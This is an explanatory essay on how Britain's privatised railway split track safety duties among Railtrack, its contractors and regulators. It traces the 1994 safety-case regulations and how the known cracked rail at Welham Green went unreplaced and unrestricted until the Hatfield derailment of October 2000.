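# Divided responsibility for track safety on Britain's privatised railway: Railtrack, its contractors and the Hatfield derailment

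## How the railway was divided and what a safety case had to show

Railtrack owned and ran Britain's railway network from 1994 to 2002, including the rails, signals, bridges, tunnels and most of the stations. It paid other companies to inspect the track, repair it and replace it when it wore out, rather than using its own staff. On 17 October 2000, a rail that both Railtrack and its contractor knew was defective broke under an express train near Hatfield, a town north of London, and four people died.

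Railtrack had an accepted safety case at the time of the Hatfield derailment. A safety case is a document in which an operator sets out its risks and how it controls them, and another body must accept it before the operator may operate. Understanding how a rail could break despite the accepted safety case requires knowing what each company did on the privatised railway and which of them had to account for their safety to an outside body.

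### From one railway to many companies

Before 1994 nearly all of this was the business of British Rail, the state-owned operator. It owned the track and the trains, and employed the drivers, the signallers, the people who walked the line looking for faults and the engineers who decided what to do about them. It had separate units for track and structures, for signalling and for electrification, according to a Railway Gazette account of how track maintenance changed hands, but they were all parts of one employer. If an engineer wanted trains to slow down over a bad rail and the managers responsible for punctuality objected, the dispute could go to someone with authority over both, and no contract was involved.

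The Conservative government set out its plan to privatise British Rail in July 1992. Railtrack, then still state-owned, took over the network on 1 April 1994. *The railway industry in Great Britain*, a May 1996 description of the new structure, lists some 16,000 kilometres of route, around 40,000 bridges, viaducts and tunnels, and over 9,000 level crossings. Railtrack earned most of its money by charging train operators to use the track. It got no direct subsidy but depended on public money indirectly, because the operators were heavily subsidised.

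Passenger services went to 25 train operating companies. The Franchising Director, a public official, awarded franchises to private bidders, giving them the right and the obligation to run certain services for a fixed number of years. The operators generally rented their trains from three leasing companies, Angel, Eversholt and Porterbrook.

In December 1993 the transport minister Roger Freeman approved a plan to put the track workforce in a new British Rail division, British Rail Infrastructure Services, which would work for Railtrack under contract from April 1994. According to Hansard (1993), the official record of Parliament, British Rail was then to split the division into two groups of companies, one for maintenance and the other for renewal and other capital schemes, and sell them all by April 1996. Freeman's reason was that an open market in this work would make its supply "competitive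 and efficient". Railway Gazette describes the motive as introducing competition to cut costs.

The sales roughly kept to the timetable, and most took place within five months. According to a list that Viscount Goschen, a government minister, gave the House of Lords in June 1996, printed in Hansard (1996), the three leasing companies were sold between 8 January and 2 February of that year. The first two privately run passenger franchises started on 4 February. British Rail sold, or signed contracts to sell, all seven of its maintenance companies between mid-February and 21 May, and five of its six renewal companies between 8 February and 23 May. The government floated Railtrack on the stock market on 20 May for £1.93 billion.

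Six contracting firms bought the seven maintenance companies, and the work came in 35 contracts, each for a particular area. Railway Gazette dates their signing to September 1995. On Goschen's list, British Rail sold none of the maintenance or renewal companies until February 1996, so the terms for maintaining the track were apparently settled while British Rail still owned the companies. According to *The railway industry in Great Britain*, most maintenance and renewal contracts ran for five to seven years from April 1994. The biggest buyer was Balfour Beatty, a construction group whose subsidiary Balfour Beatty Rail Maintenance Ltd had the Hatfield contract. When Richard Hope interviewed the managing director of its rail business, the firm was hoping to sell the same service to railways abroad. Railtrack was unusual in having contracted out every aspect of the work. Hiring contractors for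 particular jobs on the track was normal, as Hope pointed out, since France and Italy put track renewal out to competition and specialist firms tested and ground rails all over North America.

Railtrack divided itself into geographical zones, each under a director who reported to the chief executive. The contractors' areas broadly matched the zones, according to the Science Museum Group's *Railtrack Group PLC*. Each stretch of line therefore involved Railtrack as the owner, a maintenance contractor that inspected the rails and did routine repairs, a renewal contractor that replaced rails past repair, and one or more train companies. A maintenance contractor that found a worn-out rail could not replace it itself, because replacement was another company's contract and Railtrack had to arrange it.

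| | Track and signalling | Passenger trains |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Railtrack | Three leasing companies |
| Day-to-day operation | Railtrack | 25 train operators |
| Inspection and routine repair | Seven maintenance companies, under contract to Railtrack | Train operators, in depots leased from Railtrack |
| Replacement of worn-out track | Six renewal companies, under separate contracts | – |
| Holder of the safety case | Railtrack | Each train operator |
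| Body that accepted the safety case | Health and Safety Executive | Railtrack |
| Enforcement of safety law | Railway Inspectorate | Railway Inspectorate |
| Economic regulation | Rail Regulator | Rail Regulator for licences, Franchising Director for franchises and subsidy |

Several of the public bodies in the table have similar names. The Health and Safety Commission advised ministers and proposed new safety law for all industries. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) enforced safety law, and its Railway Inspectorate dealt with railways. The Rail Regulator was a separate economic regulator who granted operating licences and approved the terms, including the price, on which train companies used Railtrack's lines.

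### Why the Health and Safety Commission chose safety cases

In July 1992, as the privatisation plan came out, Freeman told Parliament that the government was asking the Commission to study how the plan would affect safety and to make detailed recommendations (Hansard, 1992). The Commission's chairman, Sir John Cullen, warned potential rail contractors that without tight controls privatisation could bring more and worse accidents. The Independent reported that he worried companies with little or no experience of running a railway might enter the industry, with staff who knew little about railway safety.

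In its 1993 report, the Commission chose the safety case as its remedy. The thesis *The UK Rail Industry 1993-2000* traces the railway version to the nuclear and oil industries. In 1988 an explosion and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry (and a different man from the Commission's chairman), made recommendations that the government put into law as offshore safety case regulations in 1992. The HSE (1995) was still evaluating how well those regulations worked while the railway was adopting the same approach.

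Under conventional safety law, the state writes detailed rules and an inspector checks whether people keep them. A safety case shifts some of this work to the operator, which must identify what could go wrong in its own operation, explain what it does about it, and persuade somebody else that this is good enough. Johnson's *Safety Cases* summarises the contents of the railway version as a safety policy with objectives, a risk assessment, the systems for managing safety and the measures for controlling risk.

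Safety cases had a fairly clear attraction for an industry about to split into dozens of companies. British Rail could rely on habit and the chain of command for much of its safety arrangements because the people who had to work together already belonged to the same organisation, an advantage that separate companies lack. If each company has to write down how it controls its risks, and somebody compares the documents, there is at least a chance to notice when two companies each think the other is dealing with a problem. A newcomer also has to show that it has thought about running a railway before it runs one, which bears on Sir John Cullen's worry about inexperience.

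His warning covered track contractors as well as train companies. The law based on the Commission's proposals required only train companies, station operators and Railtrack to prepare a safety case. Even so, the transport minister John Watts told Parliament in February 1996 that the government had implemented the Commission's recommendations in full (Hansard, 1996).

### Who accepted whose safety case

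The *Railways (Safety Case) Regulations 1994* came into force on 28 February 1994, a month before Railtrack took over. They were still in force when the Hatfield derailment happened. The *Railways (Safety Case) Regulations 2000* replaced them on 31 December 2000.

The 1994 Regulations placed duties on three sorts of "railway operator": those who controlled the infrastructure, those who operated trains and those who operated stations. The "infrastructure controller" was in practice Railtrack. None of these operators could lawfully operate without an accepted safety case. Railtrack submitted its safety case to the HSE and could accept other operators' safety cases only after the HSE had accepted its own. A train operator submitted its safety case to Railtrack, which had to accept it at least 28 days before the trains ran. The operator also had to agree in writing to comply with any reasonable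 request from Railtrack that bore on Railtrack's safety duties. Railtrack accepted the safety case for a station if it owned the station, another company operated it and Railtrack controlled all the track serving it. Otherwise the HSE accepted it, after hearing Railtrack's views.

Companies already operating in February 1994 had two years to get their safety cases accepted. Railtrack's grace period ended sooner for any train service whose operator submitted a safety case before the two years were up.

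"Accepting" a safety case meant different things for the HSE and Railtrack. The HSE accepted a safety case by stating that it was satisfied with the case for health and safety made out in the whole document. Railtrack had to consider only those procedures in a train operator's safety case that affected Railtrack's own legal duties. It had to be satisfied that, "when properly implemented" alongside the procedures in the other safety cases Railtrack had written or accepted, they would be capable of keeping Railtrack within the law. Railtrack was therefore checking whether the operator's arrangements fitted with its own, assuming that everyone followed their written procedures, and not whether the operator was safe in general.

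This arrangement meant that Railtrack judged the safety cases of its own customers, whose access charges kept it in business. The Regulations gave some protection against Railtrack wrongly accepting or rejecting a safety case. Railtrack had to tell the HSE whenever it received a safety case, record how it examined the case and what it found, and send the HSE a copy of each case it accepted. According to Johnson, the Inspectorate saw the train operators' safety cases to make sure that Railtrack considered them properly. A company whose safety case was rejected could appeal to the Secretary of State, who had to take account of any advice from the Health and Safety Commission before deciding.

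### What the document had to contain

Schedule 1 of the Regulations listed what a safety case had to contain. The operator had to describe the operation, the premises and equipment, the technical specifications, and the operating and maintenance procedures so far as they affected safety. It also had to state its safety policy and objectives, report the significant findings of its risk assessment, and give its procedures for accidents and emergencies and for designing and buying equipment.

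For certain subjects, the operator had to "demonstrate" that its arrangements were adequate, not just describe them. These included the management system, the organisation for carrying out the safety policy, employees' competence, accident investigation, audit, and the passing of safety information within the company and to other railway operators whose work it affected. The auditors could be the operator's own employees, provided they were independent enough of the system to audit it objectively.

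Paragraph 12 required the operator to give particulars of its arrangements for managing work done on its property by people other than its employees. The wording is weaker than for the subjects just listed, because it required particulars of the arrangements but not particulars *to demonstrate* that they were adequate. This difference in drafting may not have mattered much, since the HSE still had to be satisfied with the safety case as a whole. But paragraph 12 covered all the physical work on Railtrack's track, whereas for a train company it might cover a fairly small part of the business.

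Schedule 2 added requirements for the infrastructure controller alone. Railtrack had to set out how it would scrutinise other companies' safety cases, what criteria it would use to accept them, and how it would make sure that train and station operators then followed the procedures in them. The Schedule contained no similar requirements about contractors.

Once a safety case was accepted, regulation 7 required the operator to make sure that people followed the procedures in it, and failing to do so was a crime. The operator had a defence if it could prove that following the procedure would have been less safe in the circumstances and that there had been no time to revise the document. It also had a defence if it could prove that the fault lay in someone else's failure to co-operate and that it had itself taken all reasonable precautions. The operator had to send any revision that materially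 changed the document back to the body that had accepted it, unless, for a train operator, Railtrack replied that the change did not affect Railtrack's own duties. The operator also had to review the whole document at least every three years.

### The contractors' position

A maintenance or renewal contractor needed no safety case under the Regulations because it did not legally control infrastructure and, as a contractor, ran neither a passenger service nor a station. When a gang closes a line to work on it, however, the contractor may well control that piece of railway. The drafters had evidently anticipated this. Under regulation 2(8), when a company took operational control of track to maintain, repair or alter it, the legal controller was still whoever would have been in control without the work, which was Railtrack.

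Under regulation 8, contractors and anyone else employing people to work on a railway operator's premises or equipment had to co-operate with that operator as far as necessary for it to comply with the Regulations. Contractors were also subject to general health and safety law, like any other employer, and to separate regulations on safety-critical work. But no public body had to examine and accept a document from a maintenance contractor before the contractor started work on the line.

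All more specific requirements reached the contractors through Railtrack. The main ones were the Railway Group Standards, the technical and operating rules for the whole industry. In April 1998 the transport minister Gavin Strang told Parliament that the standards were mandatory on Railtrack and its contractors "by virtue of Railtrack's Railway Safety Case and related contractual arrangements" (Hansard, 1998). Railtrack had undertaken in its safety case to work to the standards, and its contracts required the contractors to do the same. The contracts also required each contractor to produce a contractor assurance case, a document meant to show that the company could do the work safely. The 1994 Regulations did not require one.

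A Railtrack directorate also set the standards for the entire industry, including train operators, until the reforms that followed the crash at Ladbroke Grove in west London in October 1999. The Railway Inspectorate could enforce the law against any company on the railway, but Railtrack had the first responsibility for checking whether a contractor was inspecting and repairing the track as its contract required.

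## The cracked rail at Hatfield and the organisations that handled it

At 12.23 on 17 October 2000, the 12.10 express from London King's Cross to Leeds derailed on a curve at Welham Green, just south of Hatfield. Great North Eastern Railway, one of the 25 train operators, was running it at about 115 mph (185 km/h), the permitted speed there. The train travelled another kilometre after it derailed, according to Kemp in *Revisiting the causes of the Hatfield Rail Crash*. The locomotive and the first two coaches stayed on the track. All the other coaches came off, and the buffet car struck two of the structures supporting the overhead wires. The four people who died were all in the buffet car. More than 70 people were injured.

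A trainee was driving with a qualified supervisor next to her, although she was four weeks short of being allowed to drive at high speed under the rules. BBC News reported that the HSE had found no evidence that her driving contributed to the derailment or that vandalism was a cause.

Three days after the derailment, the HSE published its first interim report, which pointed to a form of metal fatigue in the rail called gauge corner cracking. Engineers had seen the problem at several places around the country, but the HSE admitted that it "is yet to be fully understood", as The Independent reported in *Experts say they don't understand cause of accident*.

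By the time of its second interim report, on 23 January 2001, the HSE had pieced much of the rail back together. Railway Gazette's *How the rail shattered at Hatfield* describes a reconstruction of the first 35 metres of the outer rail from the point where it first snapped. This section had broken into more than 300 pieces. According to the North Mymms History Project's *The 'Welham Green curve'* (2023), a local history that draws largely on Adrian Gray's book *East Coast Main Line Disasters*, the next 44 metres stayed whole and the 54 metres after that fragmented. The Office of Rail Regulation's final report on the derailment, published in July 2006, attributed the failure to "multiple and pre-existing fatigue cracks in the rail", as Kemp quotes it. Some of the people responsible for the track had known about the cracks for well over a year.

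### How the cracks grow and break a rail

A train wheel touches the rail over a patch about the size of a five pence coin, according to *Why Rails Crack?*, an Ingenia article by four engineers from the research effort that followed the crash. That patch carries the weight on the wheel and the forces that accelerate, brake and steer the train. After enough wheels have passed, the surface of the steel starts to crack, which engineers call rolling contact fatigue. Gauge corner cracking is the form that begins at the inner top edge of the rail, the gauge corner.

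On British track the damage almost always appears on the outer rail of a curve, and it is most likely where the radius is about 1,500 metres. The Welham Green curve had a radius of 1,462 metres. Most of the cracking was nearer the middle of the rail head, usually 15 to 25 mm from its inner face, and cracks there are more accurately called head checking. But the name gauge corner cracking is still used, and the difference matters little here because both are forms of rolling contact fatigue.

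The first cracks are hairlines, sometimes too fine to see. They enter the steel at a very shallow angle, so for a long time they grow much more along the rail than down into it. Dutton, Hobbs and colleagues measured this angle for the HSE in *Post Hatfield Rolling Contact Fatigue* (2005). They took a 304 mm length of heavily cracked, hardened rail and ground about a millimetre at a time off its inner side, photographing the cracks after each pass. No cracks were left after 44 passes. Down to a depth of about 6 mm, the cracks generally sloped at less than 15 degrees, and between 1.5 and 3 mm they ran almost parallel to the surface. Below 6 mm they tended to turn steeply downward. Most crack segments deeper than 7 mm sloped at more than 30 degrees, but only a few cracks had gone that deep, so the sample for the steep part is small.

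According to Ingenia, a crack tends to turn when it is about 30 mm long. This agrees fairly well with the measurements, since a crack of that length would reach a depth of 6 mm at a slope of only 11 or 12 degrees.

The cracks become dangerous when they turn down into the body of the rail. A shallow crack usually does no worse than loosen flakes of metal from the running surface, which engineers call spalling. Once a crack has turned down, it can grow faster, until the remaining steel can no longer carry a train. At Hatfield one crack went right through to the base of the rail.

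An ordinary broken rail snaps more or less cleanly across. But fatigue cracks of this kind grow close together, so a severely affected rail may shatter when it breaks at the first crack, as Hazell explained in the trade magazine *Rail Engineer*. The wheels then have no rail head to run on, and a derailment is much more likely.

The Hatfield rail was also a hardened type, which wears more slowly than ordinary rail. Hazell writes that the industry had not fully understood that the hardened head was more brittle and that cracks in it tended to grow faster. The North Mymms History Project adds that out-of-round wheels, poor joints and poor packing under the rail contributed to the fatigue. The rail was only about five years old. It was installed in 1995 to replace one laid in 1982, and the site already had a reputation for trouble.

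### What the inspectors could see

Railway staff looked for defects by eye and with ultrasound. In an ultrasonic test, a worker runs a probe along the top of the rail, sending pulses of sound into the steel. If the rail is intact, the sound reflects off the base. An echo from anywhere else suggests a crack.

This works well for a single crack in the middle of a rail, but it was poorly suited to the cracks at Hatfield. According to Hazell, the usual probes concentrated on the centre of the rail head and the steel below it, and were not so good at finding defects towards the edges unless these were quite large. Cracks lying close together could also confuse the signal, because the sound bounces off the upper ones before it reaches deeper ones. The HSE wrote in its second interim report, quoted by BreakingNews.ie, that the techniques "do not appear to have been developed specifically" for finding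 rolling contact fatigue.

Spalling also interfered with testing, because a probe needs good contact with the rail and cannot get it where pieces of the surface have broken away. Much of the Hatfield rail would therefore have been impossible to test. Slides by Morse, who worked on safety lessons at the industry body RSSB, show a result from September 2000, a month before the derailment, marked "untestable", with the note "total loss of rail bottom". This presumably means that no echo was coming back from the base of the rail. The test could not establish whether there was a deep crack.

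An untestable rail is different from one that has passed its test, because a surface too broken up for the probe to work is itself a reason to worry about what lies underneath. The railway's standards apparently did too little to make staff act on such a result, since Hazell says that new requirements for untestable rail were introduced because of Hatfield.

That left visual inspection, but an inspector can see only how long a crack is at the surface, not how deep it goes. Railtrack had a diagram for estimating depth from surface length, on which a crack less than 20 mm long should be no more than 5 mm deep. When Dutton and colleagues checked the 22 deepest cracks in their sample against it, four were deeper than the diagram indicated. One of them was almost 20 mm long at the surface and much deeper than 5 mm. Because they checked only the deepest cracks, they could not say how often the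 diagram was wrong for ordinary ones, but the deepest cracks are the most likely to break a rail.

### The first reports and the decision to replace the rail

At Welham Green, Balfour Beatty inspected the rail, but Railtrack had to arrange any replacement with a renewal contractor and close the line for the work. If the old rail was unsafe at full speed, someone had to impose a speed restriction until it was replaced.

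The earliest exact date for the defect comes from the trial of the two companies and five of their managers, which began in January 2005. Richard Lissack QC, prosecuting, told the jury that the rail was first identified as suffering from fatigue on 22 January 1999, almost 21 months before it broke. The BBC News report of this does not say who identified the fatigue, but Balfour Beatty was responsible for inspection. The rail was not necessarily an emergency then, but Lissack said it urgently needed replacing by February 2000.

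Other accounts give different periods, and some of the difference seems to come from dating different events:

- **About a year, or 11 months.** Railtrack and Balfour Beatty at first admitted to having known of the defect for one year, according to the World Socialist Web Site (2001). Morse's slides show a row of unlabelled dates that begins in November 1999, 11 months before the crash, and continues through the spring and summer of 2000 to January 2001. These look like the dates of the replacement job, from the first proposal through one planned date after another.
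- **Twenty-one months.** This is the prosecution's figure, counting from the identification of fatigue in January 1999.
- **Two years.** The industry's own inquiry, under the retired railway engineer John Mitchell, found evidence that Railtrack knew of "cracks in the lines" two years before the derailment, according to Liability Risk and Insurance's *Hatfield report*. This could be the 21 months rounded up, or it could refer to cracking on the line more generally.

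The World Socialist Web Site reports that quarterly ultrasonic checks had revealed serious fatigue requiring immediate action, and that there was then a proposal to replace the track within six months. Its account needs some caution because the site is openly political and was relaying a draft of the industry inquiry leaked to the Financial Times. A six-month deadline is hard to reconcile with a need for immediate action, but if the proposal dates from November 1999, the deadline would match the first planned date for the work, May 2000.

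During the same winter, engineers at Railtrack grew worried about this kind of cracking in general. The North Mymms History Project traces their concern to a problem with a rail in Durham in late 1999. According to Kemp, a letter in December 1999 warned that Railtrack's existing specification was not enough to guard against this type of fatigue. This may well be the letter from David Ventry, Railtrack's head of track, that came up at the trial and recommended more checking.

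Lissack said that Balfour Beatty's civil engineer had attended a conference that discussed the Ventry letter, and that he should have told the track engineers to go back at once to every place where they knew of gauge corner cracking. The Independent quotes Lissack as saying that the engineer "did nothing". This was an allegation, and the engineer was among the five managers acquitted of every charge. But it shows how the warning was supposed to travel, from someone at Railtrack's headquarters who saw a danger in cracks already on record to the people at a different company who could go and look at them.

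In early 2000 the Railtrack engineers responsible for the East Coast Main Line reviewed the whole route and listed the sites where the cracking posed a significant risk. The curves at Hatfield and Welham Green were among the highest priorities. By this stage Railtrack knew that the rail at Hatfield was cracked and had decided to replace it.

### Six months beside the track

The plan was to replace the rails at Hatfield first and then those at Welham Green in May 2000. The engineers soon decided Welham Green could not wait, and eventually moved its work forward to the third week of April. The new rail arrived on 28 April, according to the North Mymms History Project. If these dates are right, it came about a week too late for the work it was meant for.

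The new rail then lay beside the old one for nearly six months. The North Mymms History Project, following Gray, blames work at Hatfield that overran and delayed the job at Welham Green. Railway Gazette reported that the prosecution blamed a dispute over possessions, which are periods when the line is closed to trains so that people can work on it. The two explanations are compatible, because a job that overruns uses up time that the next job needs. More possessions are then needed, and on a busy main line each one means delays or cancellations.

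The renewal contractor could fit the new rail only if Railtrack gave it access to the line for long enough, at a time when it had workers and machinery ready. Balfour Beatty, which inspected the old rail every week, had no contract to fit the new one. The proposed date for the work kept changing, and the last one was at the start of 2001.

A postponement should have prompted somebody to ask whether the old rail could safely last until the new date. Hazell says that Railtrack put off the replacement without doing anything to reduce the risk in the meantime. The industry later introduced a procedure that requires someone to review the risk whenever a track renewal does not take place as planned.

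Meanwhile Balfour Beatty's staff continued their weekly inspections. Anyone standing on the track at Welham Green had only about four seconds between seeing a 115 mph express and being hit by it. The inspectors therefore often looked at the rail from the cess, the strip of ground beside the track, where they were safer but farther from cracks that could be hard to see even close up.

Some inspectors may not have known what to look for. Morse's slides quote a person, evidently a railway worker, who had "never been trained to recognise Gauge Corner Cracking" or to understand its risks. It is hard to say how much difference better training would have made at this site, since Railtrack had already put the site near the top of its list. But a trained inspector might have noticed that the rail was getting worse and insisted that it could not wait.

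The last visual inspection took place in the week before the derailment, according to BreakingNews.ie. It was probably on 9 October, a date highlighted in Morse's slides. By then, the September ultrasonic test had recorded the rail as untestable and the new rail had been lying beside the line since spring, but trains were still running at full speed.

### The missing speed restriction

Replacing the rail required several organisations to agree on a time and place. A temporary speed restriction would have been much simpler because it needed no new rail, renewal contractor or possession, and it could have stayed in force each time the replacement was postponed. Lower speed puts less force on a damaged rail, and if the rail breaks anyway, the train has less energy to dissipate.

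Speed restrictions were a familiar precaution. In the last years of British Rail, a test train checked rails with ultrasound, and engineers often imposed 20 mph limits until someone on foot could verify the defects it reported. According to Hazell, many of those defects could not be found. The defect at Welham Green was not in doubt, because people had already identified it, ranked it as urgent and delivered the replacement rail.

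Railtrack and Balfour Beatty both appear to have been able to get a speed restriction imposed. Railtrack controlled the line and knew that the replacement was late, and Balfour Beatty was inspecting the rail. The Investigation Board, which the Health and Safety Commission set up to oversee the inquiry into the derailment, later said that track contractors should be ready to impose speed restrictions, among other measures, when they learned of a dangerous defect. It also told Railtrack to specify who was responsible for imposing them where track had seriously deteriorated, which suggests that this had not been clear to everyone in 2000.

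Each company also had reasons not to slow the trains. A speed restriction on the East Coast Main Line would have delayed every express that passed over it, and Railtrack treated train delays as its most important target. Gray, drawing on the final report, describes a "marked reluctance to impose speed limits". While the replacement always seemed to be a few weeks away, the companies may have been tempted to think that a restriction was not worth the delays. That argument would already have been poor in April, and it would have become much weaker by October.

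The prosecution concentrated on the last four and a half months, from about the beginning of June. According to The Independent, Lissack told the court that the five managers had realised there were many defects and should have followed the rules for dealing with them. By June the new rail had already been on site for a month, so the companies could no longer blame the delay on a lack of materials.

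RSSB's *Remembering Hatfield* concludes that the industry "collectively" failed to act on the warnings it had about this location. That is fair, but the companies failed in different ways. Balfour Beatty kept inspecting a rail it could not replace, and did not get the trains slowed. Railtrack ordered the new rail but did not get it fitted, and let trains run at full speed while the old one stayed in place.

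According to the Health and Safety Commission's *Recommendations by the Hatfield Investigation Board* (August 2002), the direct cause of the derailment was that a train travelled at the permitted speed over a rail already identified as in poor condition, which the railway should have either replaced or put under a temporary speed restriction.

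## How Railtrack's control was meant to reach the track

Railtrack already had a line standard, RT/CE/S/103, that listed the minimum action to take when someone found a broken or defective rail like the one at Welham Green. The transport minister Keith Hill told Parliament that Railtrack "expects its contractors to comply with its standards and to employ competent trained staff" (Hansard, 2001).

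That expectation contains a simple commitment that a competent person will look at the rail and, if it is defective, somebody will do what the safety standard requires. Railtrack made the commitment, but a trackside worker had to keep it, and there could be up to three other companies between them: the maintenance contractor, a subcontractor it hired, and a labour agency that supplied the subcontractor's workers.

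| Link | The promise | Who was supposed to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety case | Railtrack would manage its contractors so that they worked to its standards | HSE |
| Maintenance contract | The contractor would keep the track to those standards for an agreed price | Railtrack |
| Contractor assurance case | The contractor had the people and procedures to do this safely | Railtrack |
| Subcontract | The subcontractor would work to the same standards | The contractor that hired it |
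| Labour agency | The workers it sent would be fit for the job | The firm that hired them |
| Worker's identity card | The holder had the basic competence to be on the line | The firm sponsoring the card |

Below the HSE, one company checked another. The transport minister Tony McNulty described the upper part of this chain in July 2003, when Network Rail had replaced Railtrack but still relied on contractor assurance cases. Network Rail's accepted safety case included a system for managing contractors, which required each contractor to have an assurance case that Network Rail monitored and reviewed (Hansard, 2003). The company at the top of the chain could therefore use its contractors' assurance cases as evidence that it was meeting the commitments in its own safety case.

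Much of the evidence on how the chain worked in practice comes from Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove crash. The second part of the inquiry examined how the whole railway managed safety. Its report, published in September 2001, covers the use of contractors in chapter 4.

### What the contract paid for

Railtrack's first maintenance contracts followed a standard form called RT1A. The contractor agreed to maintain an area for a lump sum, which a deflator in the contract reduced over time. Railway Gazette explains that Railtrack had assumed private firms could cut the cost of maintenance by 30%. Because of the deflator, Railtrack would pay less whether or not the contractors found a cheaper way to do the work.

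Railtrack specified broad results, such as the minutes of delay to trains, and left the contractor to decide how to achieve them. It also expected the contractor to monitor its own work. This is a sensible way to buy some services, since the contractor knows its own business and can profit from doing it better. But a rail can go on cracking for a year or more without delaying a train, so the customer can't detect the problem from delay figures until the rail breaks or somebody slows the trains down. If delay minutes count against the contractor, a necessary speed restriction also makes its results look worse.

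The Hatfield Investigation Board seems to have had something like this in mind. In recommendations that the Health and Safety Commission published in August 2002, the Board said Railtrack should review its contracts so that "there remains no perverse incentive" that could jeopardise track maintenance, but it did not name the incentive.

The falling price also caused problems. Iain Coucher, the deputy chief executive of Network Rail, told Railway Gazette that by about 1997-98 the contractors were clearly losing money and had tried to save as much as they could on labour. Their combined workforce fell by a third, from about 18,000 at the start of privatisation to about 12,000 by 1999. Coucher was explaining why his company had decided to take the work away from the contractors, so he had reason to emphasise the faults of the old contracts, but the headcount figures are hard to dismiss. Some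 of the reduction may have been real efficiency, but under a lump-sum contract a firm that is losing money saves the same amount by dropping an inspection whether or not it was useful.

RT1A also put Railtrack and its contractors in conflict. According to Coucher, the privatisation had provided for routine maintenance and renewal but had more or less left out the heavy maintenance in between, which extends the life of old track. A contractor on a fixed price would say that the track was too old to maintain and that Railtrack should renew it. Railtrack's staff would answer that it could still be maintained, without knowing its actual condition. Each side argued for the work that the other would pay for, so it was difficult to treat either's opinion as purely engineering advice.

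That quarrel does not explain Hatfield, because Railtrack had agreed to replace the rail by early 2000. But the division of work between contracts did matter there. Hill's list shows that Balfour Beatty's contract for the southern part of the East Coast Main Line, which included Hatfield, ran from April 1994 to March 2001, so the RT1A form very probably still applied when the rail broke. Another contractor, Jarvis, held the contract for renewing plain line in the same zone from January 1998 to May 2003, so replacing the rail came under that contract.

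Contracts were also a slow way to pass on warnings. The Investigation Board wanted Railtrack to be able to tell contractors about safety-critical information and changed standards "without requiring lengthy contract amendment procedures". Once an instruction was part of the work a contractor had priced, changing it could mean negotiating who would pay for the extra work. This arrangement was poorly suited to gauge corner cracking, which was little understood.

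### What an assurance case could show

The contractor assurance case was supposed to establish whether a firm could do the work safely, since a price and a specification did not. Railtrack also considered safety before it chose a contractor. By January 2001, according to the criteria that Hill gave Parliament, it judged bids under 21 headings. Fourteen were technical, including one for information about subcontractors, and four were commercial. The other three, grouped as "assurance", covered proposals for safety, the environment and quality. Railtrack then combined the technical, commercial and assurance parts by identifying each bid's risks and advantages and adjusting the bid's price to reflect them.

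Adding a sum to each bid for weaknesses in its safety proposals stops a buyer from simply taking the lowest quote, because a firm with weak proposals would look more expensive than the price it had quoted. But a low enough price could still make up for a weakness in safety, provided the bid met the basic requirements. The method also required somebody at Railtrack to know enough to put a sensible figure on the weakness.

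Both the bid and the assurance case describe what a firm intends to do. A contractor can have an excellent written procedure for defective rails and not follow it, or follow it only where it has enough people. Railtrack had to inspect the work to find out. The Investigation Board recommended more evaluation of contractors "based on observation of activities and end products", which suggests that Railtrack had been relying too much on documents. Nearly two years after the derailment, the Board was also still telling Railtrack to start installing systems that would give it access to basic information, such as the number of track defects and whether contractors were walking the track as often as planned.

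In the weeks after Hatfield, the Mail on Sunday obtained a leaked internal audit by senior staff at Balfour Beatty's rail maintenance headquarters in York. According to Building's *Contractors and engineers ordered to declare all safety risks*, the problems included a failure to maintain or properly store safety records and the lack of any record of subcontractors' competence. Balfour Beatty replied that the document was a routine six-monthly report, which noted every departure from its procedures "however minor", and that the company had dealt with the items or was dealing with them on an agreed timetable.

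The reply is partly reasonable. A company that audits itself honestly will always find faults, and a newspaper can make any list of them look alarming. But the missing record of subcontractors' competence is harder to dismiss. Railtrack depended on Balfour Beatty to check its subcontractors, and without a record neither company could easily show that anyone had checked them.

Railtrack first responded to the crash by asking for more assurances. Les Mosco, one of its senior directors, wrote to the maintenance contractors and gave them until the end of the week to list the critical places on their lines and say when they would repair them. *Building* reported that he also wanted each company to confirm that its "management processes and implementation are adequate". The Association of Consulting Engineers, a trade body, warned its members that such a statement might amount to an absolute guarantee,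 which was more than their contracts required.

The engineers objected on legal grounds, and any careful lawyer would probably have given the same advice. It was still awkward, because the assurance documents were meant to give Railtrack confidence that the firms working for it managed safety adequately. When Railtrack asked for that assurance in one plain sentence, the association advised its members to be wary of signing.

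### Subcontractors and labour agencies

Railtrack had about a dozen main contractors, which passed work on to about 2,000 subcontractors, according to The Irish Times' *Railtrack fails to outsource its business*. Hill's list of seven maintenance contractors and a handful of firms that did only renewals is fairly close to the first figure. Cullen also put the number of firms at about 2,000, with about 100,000 workers between them.

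That is more than eight times the number of people the maintenance contractors employed in 1999. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the larger one must include workers on renewals and on big projects like the modernisation of the West Coast Main Line, and perhaps many people who only occasionally went on the track. But Railtrack's safety case covered the work of all of them. Railtrack had direct contracts with only a small fraction of the firms, so it had to trust its contractors to pass on its standards to the rest and enforce them.

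*Factors influencing the safe management of contractors on major hazard installations* (Beale, 2003), a conference paper for chemical engineers, describes the railway unions' concerns about subcontracting. In the unions' account, a company contracts out the work, the contractor employs subcontractors, and the subcontractors bring in temporary agency workers with low pay, no job security and no career prospects. People with no stake in the railway thus replace committed, well-trained staff. The unions opposed contracting out anyway, and an agency worker can be as careful as anyone else. But Beale, who worked for a chemical company and had no obvious stake in the argument, thought that other dangerous industries should take the concern seriously.

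Beale attributes slipping standards more to money than to motivation. Contracting out often looks cheap because the company has not budgeted for supervising the contractor. It then checks too little, and the standard of work falls gradually, then faster once the contractor notices that nobody is checking. Beale also points out that contractors under pressure to finish a job quickly have little reason to spend time talking to one another, and that a contractor may breach an important standard because nobody agreed on it before signing the contract.

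In one example Cullen found, firms let contracts on a Tuesday for work on the following Saturday. That left only three clear days to find workers, confirm that they were competent, tell them about the site and explain whose rules applied. A good firm with a regular gang might manage this, but one that had to ring round the agencies would have been tempted to take anyone who was free and held the right card.

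Railtrack eventually decided that the chains of subcontractors were too long. While in administration, a form of insolvency, it announced that it would cut the number of subcontractors and labour agencies to improve safety, according to a Dow Jones report reprinted by BLET, an American train drivers' union. Its maintenance contractors were to employ 85% of the track workforce directly by December 2003.

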